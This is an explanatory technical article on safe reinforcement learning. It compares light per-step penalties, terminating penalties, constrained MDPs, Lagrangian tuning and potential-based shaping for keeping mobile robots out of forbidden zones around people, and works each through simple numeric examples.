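# Light penalties and terminating penalties in reinforcement learning: do agents learn to stay out of forbidden zones around people?

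## The two designs and the problem they address

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Engineers use it to train robots, including some that move around places where people walk and work. The designer decides what counts towards the score, and can use it in two ways to discourage a robot from coming too close to people. A light penalty subtracts a little each time the robot comes too close and lets it carry on. A terminating penalty subtracts once, usually a lot, and ends the attempt immediately. Both rules are easy to write, but it is harder to predict whether a robot trained under either one will stay away from people. That depends on details such as the length of the detour and the other rewards and penalties the robot can receive.

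### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step, the learning program, called the agent, receives a state and selects an action. For a mobile robot, the state might consist of its own position and speed and those of the people nearby, and an action might be a steering command. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, so a policy can choose partly at random.

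An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. It can end because the agent reaches its goal or because time runs out. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark of safety tasks built on the video game Doom, cuts episodes off after 2,100 time steps. A designer can also make a particular event end the episode early.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training changes the policy so as to raise the average return. Usually later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that the return is

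$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Tomilin and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward of 20 that is ten steps away counts for about 18. At a γ of 0.9, it would count for about 7, and distant rewards and penalties would have little influence on what the agent learns to do.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to cross a room where a person is standing. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and +20 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The forbidden zone is the set of states that the designer wants the agent never to enter, which here is the space within a fixed distance of the person. The direct route takes 6 steps, and the third and fourth are in the zone. A detour takes 10 steps and stays outside it.

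| Route | Steps | Steps inside the zone | Return with no penalty and no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 2 (the third and fourth) | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

With these rewards, a well-trained robot drives past the person because that route earns 14, while keeping away takes four extra steps and earns 10. The learning has worked correctly, but the reward contains no term for the person.

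*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls a constraint of this sort tight, meaning that the best policy without the constraint breaks it. A constraint is loose if that policy would have satisfied it anyway. The paper's examples of loose constraints come from simulated walking robots that must not fall over. A robot lying on the floor does not get far, so the task reward already trains it to stay upright. The task reward therefore helps a penalty work on a walking robot, but in the room with the person it favors breaking the constraint.

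The example is much simpler than a real room. The person stands still, the robot's moves always succeed, and there are only two routes.

### Light penalties, terminating penalties and hard constraints

A violation is a time step on which the agent is inside the forbidden zone or breaks another stated limit. A light penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward at each violation, and the episode continues. On the direct route, the robot would incur this penalty twice and still collect its 20 at the goal. A terminating penalty ends the episode at the first violation. On the direct route, the episode would end at the third step, before the robot reached the goal.

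Terminating penalties are usually large, but they don't have to be, because ending the episode also takes away any reward the agent could still have collected. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) changed a navigation task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated test environments, so that any collision with a hazard ended the episode with a reward of only −1. In the ordinary version of the task, which Sun and colleagues used, entering a dangerous region adds 1 to a running count and the simulated robot keeps driving.

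A task in HASARD has the same pair of rules. The agent starts with 1,000 health points and collects items on platforms above lava. In the standard version, it loses one point for each time step on the lava. In the other version, the first touch removes all its remaining points and ends the episode. Tomilin and colleagues call that version a "hard constraint". The label is common, but it obscures a difference that is important near people. Strictly speaking, a hard constraint is a requirement that the agent may not violate for any amount of reward, and a terminating penalty approximates such a constraint without enforcing it.

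The gap arises during training because an agent that learns from penalties finds out where the zone is by entering it and losing reward. Early policies are close to random, and many algorithms deliberately keep some randomness so that the agent continues to try new things. In one experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the agent took a random action about one time in ten. Because the episode ends only after the agent enters the zone, termination can limit how long each visit lasts but can't prevent that visit.

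After training, the robot can still enter the zone. Its policy is typically a neural network trained on a finite amount of experience, so it can misjudge an arrangement of people that never came up in training. A wheel can also slip. The termination rule usually no longer helps at that point, because ending an episode in the training software does not move a real robot away from a person. Even a flawless policy only maximises return, so it will enter the zone if the penalty is below the threshold penalty, the value above which the best policy stays out. A designer who needs enforcement has to add something other than the reward, such as a safety filter that replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out.

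How much this matters depends on what a violation does to the person. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving. It accepts soft constraints, including penalties, for exploration in simulation, limits that express a preference, and violations the system can recover from. A zone around a person can contain both kinds of case, since crossing its outer edge may only cause discomfort, while reaching its centre means hitting the person.

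### A budget of violations, or none

Another approach takes the person out of the reward altogether and gives violations an account of their own. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the reward $r_t$ a separate cost $c_t$, which here is 1 on a time step with a violation and 0 otherwise. In the form that Sun and colleagues use, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le d .$$

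Here π is the policy, H is the episode length, and 𝔼 is the average over episodes. The budget d is the highest average number of violations per episode that the designer will accept. Many papers discount both sums.

The formula is closely related to a light penalty. The Lagrangian method, a standard way of solving it, multiplies the cost by a factor λ, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts λ during training until the violations stay within the budget. A light penalty uses the same subtraction, but the designer picks λ by hand and keeps it fixed.

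In the room with two routes, a budget of 2 permits the direct route and a budget of 0 forces the detour. With a budget of 1, the robot can take the direct route on half of its runs and the detour on the other half. This meets the constraint, with an average of one violation and an average return of 12, but when the robot takes the direct route, it still drives through the zone as it would with no constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that a positive budget permits states and actions with a very high cost as long as the chance of reaching them is small.

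Sun and colleagues therefore separate budget tasks from binary tasks, in which one violation makes the whole run unsafe. Budgets in common benchmarks can be well above zero, and the Safety Gym task they used allows a total cost of 25 per episode. Another of their tasks, in which the agent gathers apples among bombs, allows only 0.1, or one bomb in ten games.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive budget is never right for a robot near people. Budgets suit things like battery charge and wear, they write, but "Robots operating near humans cannot afford collisions". They therefore set d to zero. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if the probability of any violation is zero, so a condition on averages becomes a condition on every run. Tomilin and colleagues take a different view of self-driving cars. They argue that perfect safety is out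 of reach because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are limited, so the sensible aim is to keep unsafe behaviour as low as possible.

They differ in whether zero violations is attainable. If a person can walk up to a robot faster than the robot can back away, no policy avoids every violation, and the formula with d = 0 has no solution. The designer then has to accept a budget above zero or draw the zone differently, for example by counting only the approaches that the robot itself makes. In the example, the person stands still and the detour is open, so zero tolerance is the right standard.

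How violations are counted also affects comparisons between the two penalties. A terminating penalty ends the episode at the first violation, so each episode has at most one, whereas a light penalty allows one at every time step. An agent trained with termination can therefore have far fewer violations per episode and still enter the zone in just as many episodes. Wachi and colleagues list constraints on the expected number of unsafe time steps and on the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode. That probability, the share of episodes with at least one violation, is the fairer basis for comparing the designs.

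### Safe exploration and the 2016 problem list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design: negative side effects, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose), oversight that takes too many resources to provide often, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. The field has moved on since then, though *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still re-examined these categories. Safe exploration is a problem because a learning agent has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet understand. The 2016 paper's running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

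"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) treats a known hazard as the easy case. If designers worry in advance that a robot will knock over a vase, they can give it a negative reward for doing so. The paper's concern is the other things in the room that nobody thought to name. A marked zone around a person is a hazard that somebody has named, so comparing light and terminating penalties tests the easy case, which turns out to have its own complications.

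Researchers have since used "safe exploration" for two different demands. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, asked for agents that respect safety constraints both in normal operation and during initial learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes work that holds to this stricter demand, with applications in planetary exploration and healthcare. Wagner and colleagues drop the requirement for safety during learning. They assume that training takes place in simulation or under controlled conditions, where a violation hurts nobody, and judge only the finished policy.

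Penalties alone cannot ensure safety during learning, because under both designs the agent learns by committing violations. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, described the same problem for agents that learn from human feedback, where the agent had to visit an unsafe state before a person could mark it as unsafe. They addressed it by having people rate synthetic behaviour that no agent had yet carried out. For a robot that learns from penalties, the usual solution is to train in a simulator. Violations during training therefore need to be counted separately from later ones, because they involve real people only if the robot learns on the factory floor, whereas later violations involve real people in either case.

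The choice between a light penalty and a terminating one depends on three questions: whether the trained agent stays out of the zone, what it gives up to do so, and what it does that the designer never intended. In the example, the agent must give up at least the 4 points between the two routes, but one that has learned too much caution may also give up the goal. Unintended behaviour can arise because any penalty changes which behaviour earns the highest return, and the new best behaviour may not be the detour.

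## When a light penalty leaves the zone worth entering

A light penalty reduces the robot's reward for each step it spends in the zone. In the room with two routes, call this reduction L. The direct route has two steps in the zone, so it now earns 14 − 2L, while the detour still earns 10. The robot does better by staying out only if L is greater than 2. At L = 1, the direct route earns 12, so a perfectly trained robot drives past the person on every run.

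### What moves the threshold penalty

Without discounting, the threshold is easy to work out. If the detour takes k extra steps at a cost of c each, and the direct route has n steps in the zone, the best policy stays out when

$$L > \frac{kc}{n}.$$

In the room, the shortcut saves four steps (k = 4), the robot loses 1 reward per step (c = 1), and the shortcut spends two steps in the zone (n = 2), so the penalty must exceed 2 per step in the zone to deter the robot. The goal reward drops out because the robot collects it on both routes. If a shortcut saves the same four steps but enters the zone for only one, the penalty must exceed 4, so brief intrusions are harder to deter than long ones that save the same number of steps.

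Discounting brings the goal reward back in, because the detour reaches the goal four steps later. For a goal reward R, the threshold becomes

$$L^{*} = \frac{R(\gamma^5-\gamma^9) + \gamma^6+\gamma^7+\gamma^8+\gamma^9}{\gamma^2+\gamma^3}.$$

The numerator is the return the agent loses by taking the detour, both because the goal reward comes later and because the path has four extra steps. The denominator is the weight of a penalty that falls on the third and fourth steps.

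| Version of the room | Threshold with no discounting | Threshold at γ = 0.99 | Threshold at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward 20, detour of 10 steps | 2 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Goal reward 100, detour of 10 steps | 2 | 3.8 | 14.4 |
| Goal reward 20, detour of 14 steps | 4 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

A designer can therefore make a penalty ineffective without changing it. With γ at 0.99 and a goal reward of 20, a penalty of 3 keeps the robot out of the zone. If the designer later raises the goal reward to 100, perhaps to speed up learning, the penalty needed to keep the robot out rises to 3.8, and the robot goes back to driving past the person.

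The penalty needed to keep a robot out of the zone depends on the length of the detour, which varies from room to room. With a penalty of L = 3 per step in the zone and no discounting, a robot would take five extra steps to avoid two steps in the zone, but not seven. It would therefore enter the zone mostly where the detour is long, such as in corridors, where people have little space to step aside. The same applies to waiting. If a person blocks the only way forward and will move on after t steps, waiting lowers the return by t and crossing lowers it by 2L, so this robot would wait for five steps but not for seven.

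### Why the robot may cross faster

A penalty for each time step in the zone also gives the robot a reason to hurry. Suppose it can accelerate and cover both zone steps in one, losing 2 points for the extra energy. The fast crossing takes five steps and earns 20 − 5 − 2 − L, or 13 − L. With no penalty, the robot takes the slow crossing, which earns 14. It switches to the fast crossing once L is above 1, and to the detour only once L is above 3. A designer who had considered only the two original routes might set L to 2.5 and expect the robot to keep away, but it would take the fast crossing, which would earn 10.5, compared with 10 for the detour and 9 for the slow crossing.

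Moving faster is worse for the person, because a robot at twice the speed has four times the kinetic energy and leaves the person half as long to react. Yet the violation count would fall from two per episode to one, which would look like an improvement. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes because the agent collects more by taking longer.

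Penalizing the robot for distance travelled in the zone, instead of time, removes the incentive to speed up. Both crossings then reduce the reward by 2L, and the threshold goes back to 2. The robot will still cross the zone wherever the detour is long enough.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Penalties like these are a form of reward shaping, which adds terms to the task reward to guide learning. Such terms can easily change the task by accident. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward again on every lap.

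Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged is short. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The move into an intermediate state sₜ adds γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the return, and the move out of it subtracts the same amount. Everything cancels except the two ends:

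$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = -\Phi(s_0)+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T).$$

When the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains of the shaping terms, and no action can affect it. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

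In the room, suppose the designer gives every state in the zone a potential of −5 and every other state a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 when it enters the zone, gets nothing while it stays there, and gains 5 when it leaves. With γ at 0.99, it loses 4.95 when it enters, gains 0.05 for each step it stays, and gains 5 when it leaves, and the discounted sum is again zero. The robot recovers its whole loss by leaving, whereas it never recovers a light penalty. The terms would also cancel with a potential of −5,000, so that would not make the detour the better route either.

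A potential-based shaping term can help an agent learn sooner to avoid a zone that the task reward already makes unattractive, but it cannot make avoidance optimal where the task reward favours crossing. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial estimates of how good each action is. A low potential in the zone therefore acts as an initial guess that the zone is bad, which experience with the actual rewards then corrects.

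Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the decision problem, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may change which policy is best. The designer of a forbidden zone wants that change, so a penalty that isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy is the right tool. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping terms that lack this guarantee.

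Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the potential is zero when an episode ends. This condition is easy to miss, and it matters when entering the zone ends the episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the state with no reward becomes the better choice for any discount factor γ above 10/99. Something similar happens if the zone has a potential of −5 and the episode ends there without resetting it to zero. The robot never gets the 5 back, so the shaping term acts as an ordinary terminating penalty. Resetting the potential to zero restores the guarantee, but shaping then no longer deters the robot from entering.

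The reset can also make learning more dangerous. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava that had a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The potential was the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Because the potential reset to zero when the episode ended, stepping into the lava earned a positive shaping reward. With straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal received about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping total was the same whether the agent died or succeeded, so dying was never the best policy.

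Early in training, however, the shaped agents died more often. Among agents that could see a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, 53.3% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5% without shaping. With a potential that followed the shortest open path, the early death rate was 28.9%, and agents reached the goal in 93% of final tests, compared with 76% without shaping.

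Khabibullaev and Dandekar also lowered the potential on cells next to the lava, which is close to what a designer might try around a person. This had no detectable effect on learning speed, and the early death rate was 56.3%. The opening lay in the same row as the lava, so the lower potential may also have discouraged agents from taking the only way through. Each condition had ten runs on one small task, and the comparison of death rates was exploratory, but deaths increased, as they had predicted from the formula.

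### A penalty that adjusts during training

A designer who does not know the threshold can let the training procedure search for it. This is what the Lagrangian method does with its factor λ, called the multiplier. For a budget d, an average return J_r and an average number of violations J_c, its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

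Training alternates between two operations. It improves the policy for the current multiplier λ, which acts as the penalty per violation. Then it measures the average number of violations over a batch of episodes, Ĵ_c, and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\bigr).$$

The step size η controls how fast λ reacts. The penalty rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same method to limit a vehicle's average power, with the multiplier replacing a fixed weight that an engineer would otherwise choose.

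In the room, suppose the budget is 0.5 violations per episode, η is 0.5, λ starts at 0.1, and the robot finds the best route before each update. At first it crosses the zone, committing two violations per episode, so each update raises λ by 0.75, to 0.85, 1.6 and then 2.35. That is above the threshold of 2, so the robot switches to the detour. With no violations, each update lowers λ by 0.25, to 2.1 and then 1.85, and the robot crosses again. The cycle then repeats every four updates, with one policy that crosses and three that take the detour. Violations average 0.5 per episode over the cycle, which meets the budget, but each policy commits either two per episode or none. If training stops when λ is 1.85, the finished robot crosses the zone in every episode.

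Real training changes the policy gradually, but it can also oscillate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes violations to a multiplier that reacts too slowly and overcautious policies to one that reacts too aggressively. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that when a penalty with a fixed weight grows with the square of the shortfall in safety, a small weight always leaves serious violations and a large one tends to cause rapid oscillation.

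Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treated adjusting the multiplier as a control problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). The cost limit is like a thermostat's set temperature, and the multiplier is like the heating. Their method also adjusts the multiplier according to the current size of the violation and how fast the cost is changing, which reduces overshoot. They note that the multiplier can drift away from the right value even if training starts there, because each update improves the policy only partially. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) damps oscillation by adding a second penalty factor, which rises when violations remain too large, up to a fixed limit.

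For a zone around a person, the violation budget should usually be zero. Violations cannot be negative, so the update can then never lower the multiplier λ. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses this to explain why very strict limits rarely produce oscillation. The multiplier keeps growing, and the agent increasingly ignores the task reward. A training policy that still takes some random actions will occasionally violate the limit, and each violation raises λ further. The method then finds a penalty above the threshold but cannot lower it if the robot becomes too cautious to reach its goal.

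The method also needs violations to learn how large the penalty should be. Sun and colleagues list violations during training among the possible defects of Lagrangian methods, and in the example above the robot crossed the zone under three successive penalties before it first took the detour. After training, the multiplier no longer changes in response to the robot's behavior.

### Why a fixed penalty cannot select a level of risk

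A designer might accept a small risk and look for the penalty that produces it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, show with a two-state example why this can fail. The agent starts in a safe state. One action keeps it there and earns nothing. The other earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure, followed by a penalty p. The discount factor γ is 0.1, and the designer accepts a discounted risk of at most 0.01.

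Let θ be the probability that the agent chooses the action that leads to failure. In the paper's formulas, the expected return without the penalty and the discounted risk both equal γθ, or 0.1θ. The return increases with θ, but the discounted risk can't exceed 0.01, so the best policy is to choose that action one time in ten (θ = 0.1).

With a penalty in place of the limit, the agent maximises

$$\gamma\theta\,(1-\gamma p).$$

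The extra γ appears because the penalty arrives one step after the reward. If p is below 10, the bracket is positive and the best choice is θ = 1, which means failing every time. If p is above 10, it is negative and the best choice is θ = 0. At p = 10, it is zero and every value of θ scores the same. The policy the designer wants is optimal only at p = 10, where a policy that always fails scores just as well.

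A standard result called strong duality guarantees that a penalty exists at which the desired policy ties for best, but it gives a learning algorithm no basis for choosing that policy over the others that tie with it. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow non-zero risk.

The same problem arises in the room. At L = 2, the direct route and the detour both earn 10, and so does any mixture of them. To use a budget of one violation per episode, the robot would take the direct route on half of its runs, but crossing every time earns the same reward. Raising L from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the best policy from always crossing to never crossing. The Lagrangian method has the same problem, because its multiplier hovers around the value at which the two routes tie. The problem disappears if the accepted risk is zero. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under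 certain conditions, a large enough finite penalty for failure makes every best policy safe.

### Where light penalties work better

Small penalties have advantages during training. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) observe in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement, but high ones can discourage exploration. An agent penalized heavily whenever it approaches an obstacle may stop approaching and never find the gap beside it. Massiani and colleagues also warn that arbitrarily large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

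A light penalty also lets the episode continue after a violation. When every violation ends the episode, the agent sees only a relatively small part of the environment, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. They illustrated this with an agent moving randomly through a maze with lava. Ordinary learning algorithms performed poorly under this restriction, so the researchers added a component to help the policy apply what it had learned to other states.

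A robot can end up inside the zone without making a mistake, because a person can walk towards it. A robot trained with a light penalty will have spent time in the zone and learned that leaving stops the loss, whereas one whose training episodes all ended at the boundary will have no experience of getting out. Sun and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation, since an ideal policy never commits one, but this holds for fixed hazards such as lava and not for zones that move with people.

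Light penalties can also distinguish a minor intrusion from a serious one. Suppose the zone in the room has an outer ring, where the penalty is 0.5 per step, and a core, where it is 5. The direct route spends two steps in the core and earns 14 − 10 = 4. A third route takes 8 steps, two of them in the outer ring, and earns 20 − 8 − 1 = 11. The full detour earns 10, so the robot takes the third route. This may be a sensible compromise if the outer ring marks only mild discomfort, and rewards for navigation in crowds often contain graded terms of this kind. Ending the episode at the outer boundary would prevent the compromise, and ending it only at the core would leave the discomfort unpenalized.

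The core can still be worth entering despite its penalty. If the person does not move and furniture blocks both ways around them, driving through the core earns 4 points, while standing still loses a point at every step.

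## How large a terminating penalty must be

In the room with two routes, a terminating penalty of P points ends the episode on the third step of the direct route. By then the robot has lost 3 points for its steps, so it scores −3 − P, while it still scores 10 on the detour. Even with P = 0, the robot scores 13 points more by taking the detour.

### The penalty and the lost reward

If the episode had continued, the robot would have taken three more steps and reached the goal, for a further 17 points. Termination takes those 17 points away, and the penalty comes on top. The shortcut saves only 4 points compared with the detour, so the robot stays out as long as

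$$17 + P > 4, \quad\text{or}\quad P > -13 .$$

A designer could pay the robot 12 points for entering the zone and it would still take the detour.

The lost reward depends on the task, and the designer does not set it directly. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 100 adds 80 points to the lost reward and makes the zone less attractive, whereas under a light penalty with discounting, the same change made the robot go back to driving past the person. Lowering the goal reward weakens the deterrent. If the goal is worth less than 7, the detour earns less than −3, and with P = 0 the robot earns more by entering the zone, because that ends its step costs.

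Discounting also shrinks the lost reward, because the goal is farther away than the zone. At γ = 0.9, the detour earns about 1.2 and entering the zone earns about −2.7 with P = 0, so the margin falls from 13 points to about 4. With a detour of 14 steps, the margin is below 0.1, and with 15 steps, termination alone no longer keeps this robot out.

### The early-terminated decision process

Sun and colleagues turned the terminating rule into a decision problem of its own, the early-terminated Markov decision process (ET-MDP). They start from a constrained problem with a budget d. To each state they add a running total b of the costs so far, and to the environment they add an end state $s_e$ that the agent cannot leave. While the total is within the budget, moves and rewards work as before. Once it exceeds the budget, the agent goes to the end state and receives a fixed termination reward $r_e$:

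$$T'(s,b,a)=\begin{cases}T(s,a) & b\le d\\ s_e & b>d\end{cases}\qquad r'(s,b,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a) & b\le d\\ r_e & b>d\end{cases}$$

Here T gives the next state in the original problem. In the room, $r_e$ is −P. With a budget of zero, the running total is unnecessary because the first violation ends the episode.

Sun and colleagues prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy for this new problem is also the best policy for the constrained one. A policy that respects the budget never triggers termination, so it earns the same return in both problems. If a policy breaks the budget, it earns the reward it has collected so far plus $r_e$. Episodes have a fixed maximum length, so that earlier reward is limited, and a low enough $r_e$ makes every such policy earn less than the best safe one. In the room, a policy has at most −3 points when it enters the zone and the best safe policy earns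 10, so any $r_e$ below 13 is low enough.

The proof assumes that each action has one certain outcome and that some policy satisfies the constraint. It also covers only policies that always choose the same action in the same state, which matters when the budget is above zero. In the original problem, a budget of 1 allows the half-and-half mixture of routes that earns 12 on average. In the early-terminated version, each direct run exceeds the budget on the fourth step and ends there, so the mixture loses its advantage and the detour is best. The results differ because early termination applies the budget to every run, while the original problem applies it only to the average. With a budget of zero, the two limits are equivalent.

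Termination should also save training time, because the agent doesn't have to learn its way around inside the zone. Sun and colleagues measure this with regret, the total reward an algorithm loses during learning compared with the best policy. For a problem with $|S|$ states, of which $|S_c|$ are forbidden, they show that some algorithm for the early-terminated problem satisfies

$$\frac{\text{worst-case regret on the constrained problem}}{\text{worst-case regret on the early-terminated problem}}\;\ge\;\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}$$

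whichever algorithm tackles the constrained problem. The saving comes from merging all the forbidden states into one end state. In a maze where lava covers half the floor, the ratio is close to 2. A zone with a radius of 1.5 metres covers about 7% of a room measuring 10 by 10 metres. Divided into 400 cells, such a room has about 28 forbidden ones, and the ratio is 1.07.

The bound leaves out the further saving from shorter episodes, so the real benefit may be larger. But it has two weaknesses as a guide to robots near people. It assumes that an agent cannot leave the forbidden region once it has entered, whereas a robot can back away from a person. It also takes the worst case for the constrained problem from an example in which the constraint excludes nothing, so the ratio does not compare two algorithms in the same environment.

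The theorem sets no lower limit on $r_e$, but Sun and colleagues warn that very low values can make agents overcautious in practice. They used −10 in mazes with a reward of 30 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. They also describe an agent that starts inside a closed ring of forbidden cells, with a budget that lets it cross once. If the designer sets the budget to zero, the only solution is lost and the agent can never learn how to behave outside the ring.

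### When it is too late to stop

A penalty at the boundary of the zone works by changing the robot's earlier choices, which a moving robot may have to make well in advance. Suppose a robot drives down a narrow corridor towards a person at 1 metre per second and can slow down by at most 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs 2 seconds and 1 metre to stop. If it is still moving at 1 metre per second when it is 90 centimetres from the zone, it has not yet committed a violation but can no longer avoid one.

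Massiani and colleagues analyse penalties with viability theory. A state is viable if some course of action from it avoids failure for ever, and the viability kernel is the set of all viable states. For the robot in the corridor, failure means entering the zone. At full speed, its state is viable only if it is more than 1 metre from the zone. At half that speed, 25 centimetres is enough.

Their main theorem concerns penalties for failure in a world where every action has a certain outcome. It also requires a limit $T_f$ on how many steps can pass between leaving the viability kernel and failing. Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold p* such that for any larger penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable starting state. Each of these policies also earns as much as any safe policy can. In discrete time, the following value is large enough:

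$$p^{*}=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R_U$ | The highest reward for a single step in a state from which failure is unavoidable |
| $(1-\gamma^{T_f+1})/(1-\gamma)$ | The combined discount weight of the steps up to and including failure |
| $R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}$ | The highest reward for an action that leads to an unviable state, minus the lowest for one that leads to a viable state |
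| $V_{\min}$ | The lowest return from any viable state when the agent behaves as well as it safely can |
| $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ | The factor that makes up for the discounting of a delayed penalty |

The formula compares the most rewarding way to fail with the least rewarding way to stay safe. These may occur in different parts of the environment, so the result is usually higher than the penalty the agent needs. The term $-V_{\min}$ is the lost reward from the room with two routes. It lowers the threshold when safe states lead to good outcomes and raises it when they lead to bad ones.

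In that room, the robot can stop at any time, so only the zone itself is unviable and $T_f$ is 0. The robot collects nothing after entering, so $R_U$ is zero, and it loses 1 point on each of the steps in question, so the middle term cancels. The worst safe position is just in front of the zone, where the robot has to go back two steps and then take the detour. At γ = 0.99, that position is worth about 6.5, so p* is about −6.5. Because the threshold is negative, termination alone again keeps the robot out.

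### Short-sighted agents need larger penalties

The robot in the corridor can spend almost 2 seconds braking before it fails. If it chooses an action ten times a second, that is up to 20 steps, and discounting reduces the weight of the final penalty with each step. The table gives the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ for different delays.

| Longest delay before failure | Factor at γ = 0.9 | Factor at γ = 0.99 |
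|---|---|---|
| 5 steps (0.5 seconds) | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 20 steps (2 seconds) | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 40 steps (4 seconds) | 68 | 1.5 |

Rewards on the way to failure raise the required penalty p* further. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for every step that brings it closer to a goal behind the person. It keeps collecting these points while it slides towards the zone. With a delay of 20 steps, they add about 73 to p* at γ = 0.9 and about 23 at γ = 0.99.

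More foresight doesn't always lower the threshold. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units and the fall takes 1. They measure foresight with a time scale τ, where rewards much further away than τ count for little. Their formula gives a threshold of about 27 at τ = 0.25 and 4.3 at τ = 2, but 5.9 at τ = 100. The threshold rises again because a far-sighted robot gives full weight to all the points lost in crossing, and falling off the shelf ends those losses.

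They also computed thresholds for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite was rewarded only for resting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. A reward of 1 for being near the target distance, at any speed, raised the required penalty to 111, because the satellite could collect this reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. When the designer instead penalised speed and thruster use, the required terminating penalty was 136, because some safe manoeuvres were now heavily penalised. The discount factor was 0.6, which makes the agent very short-sighted.

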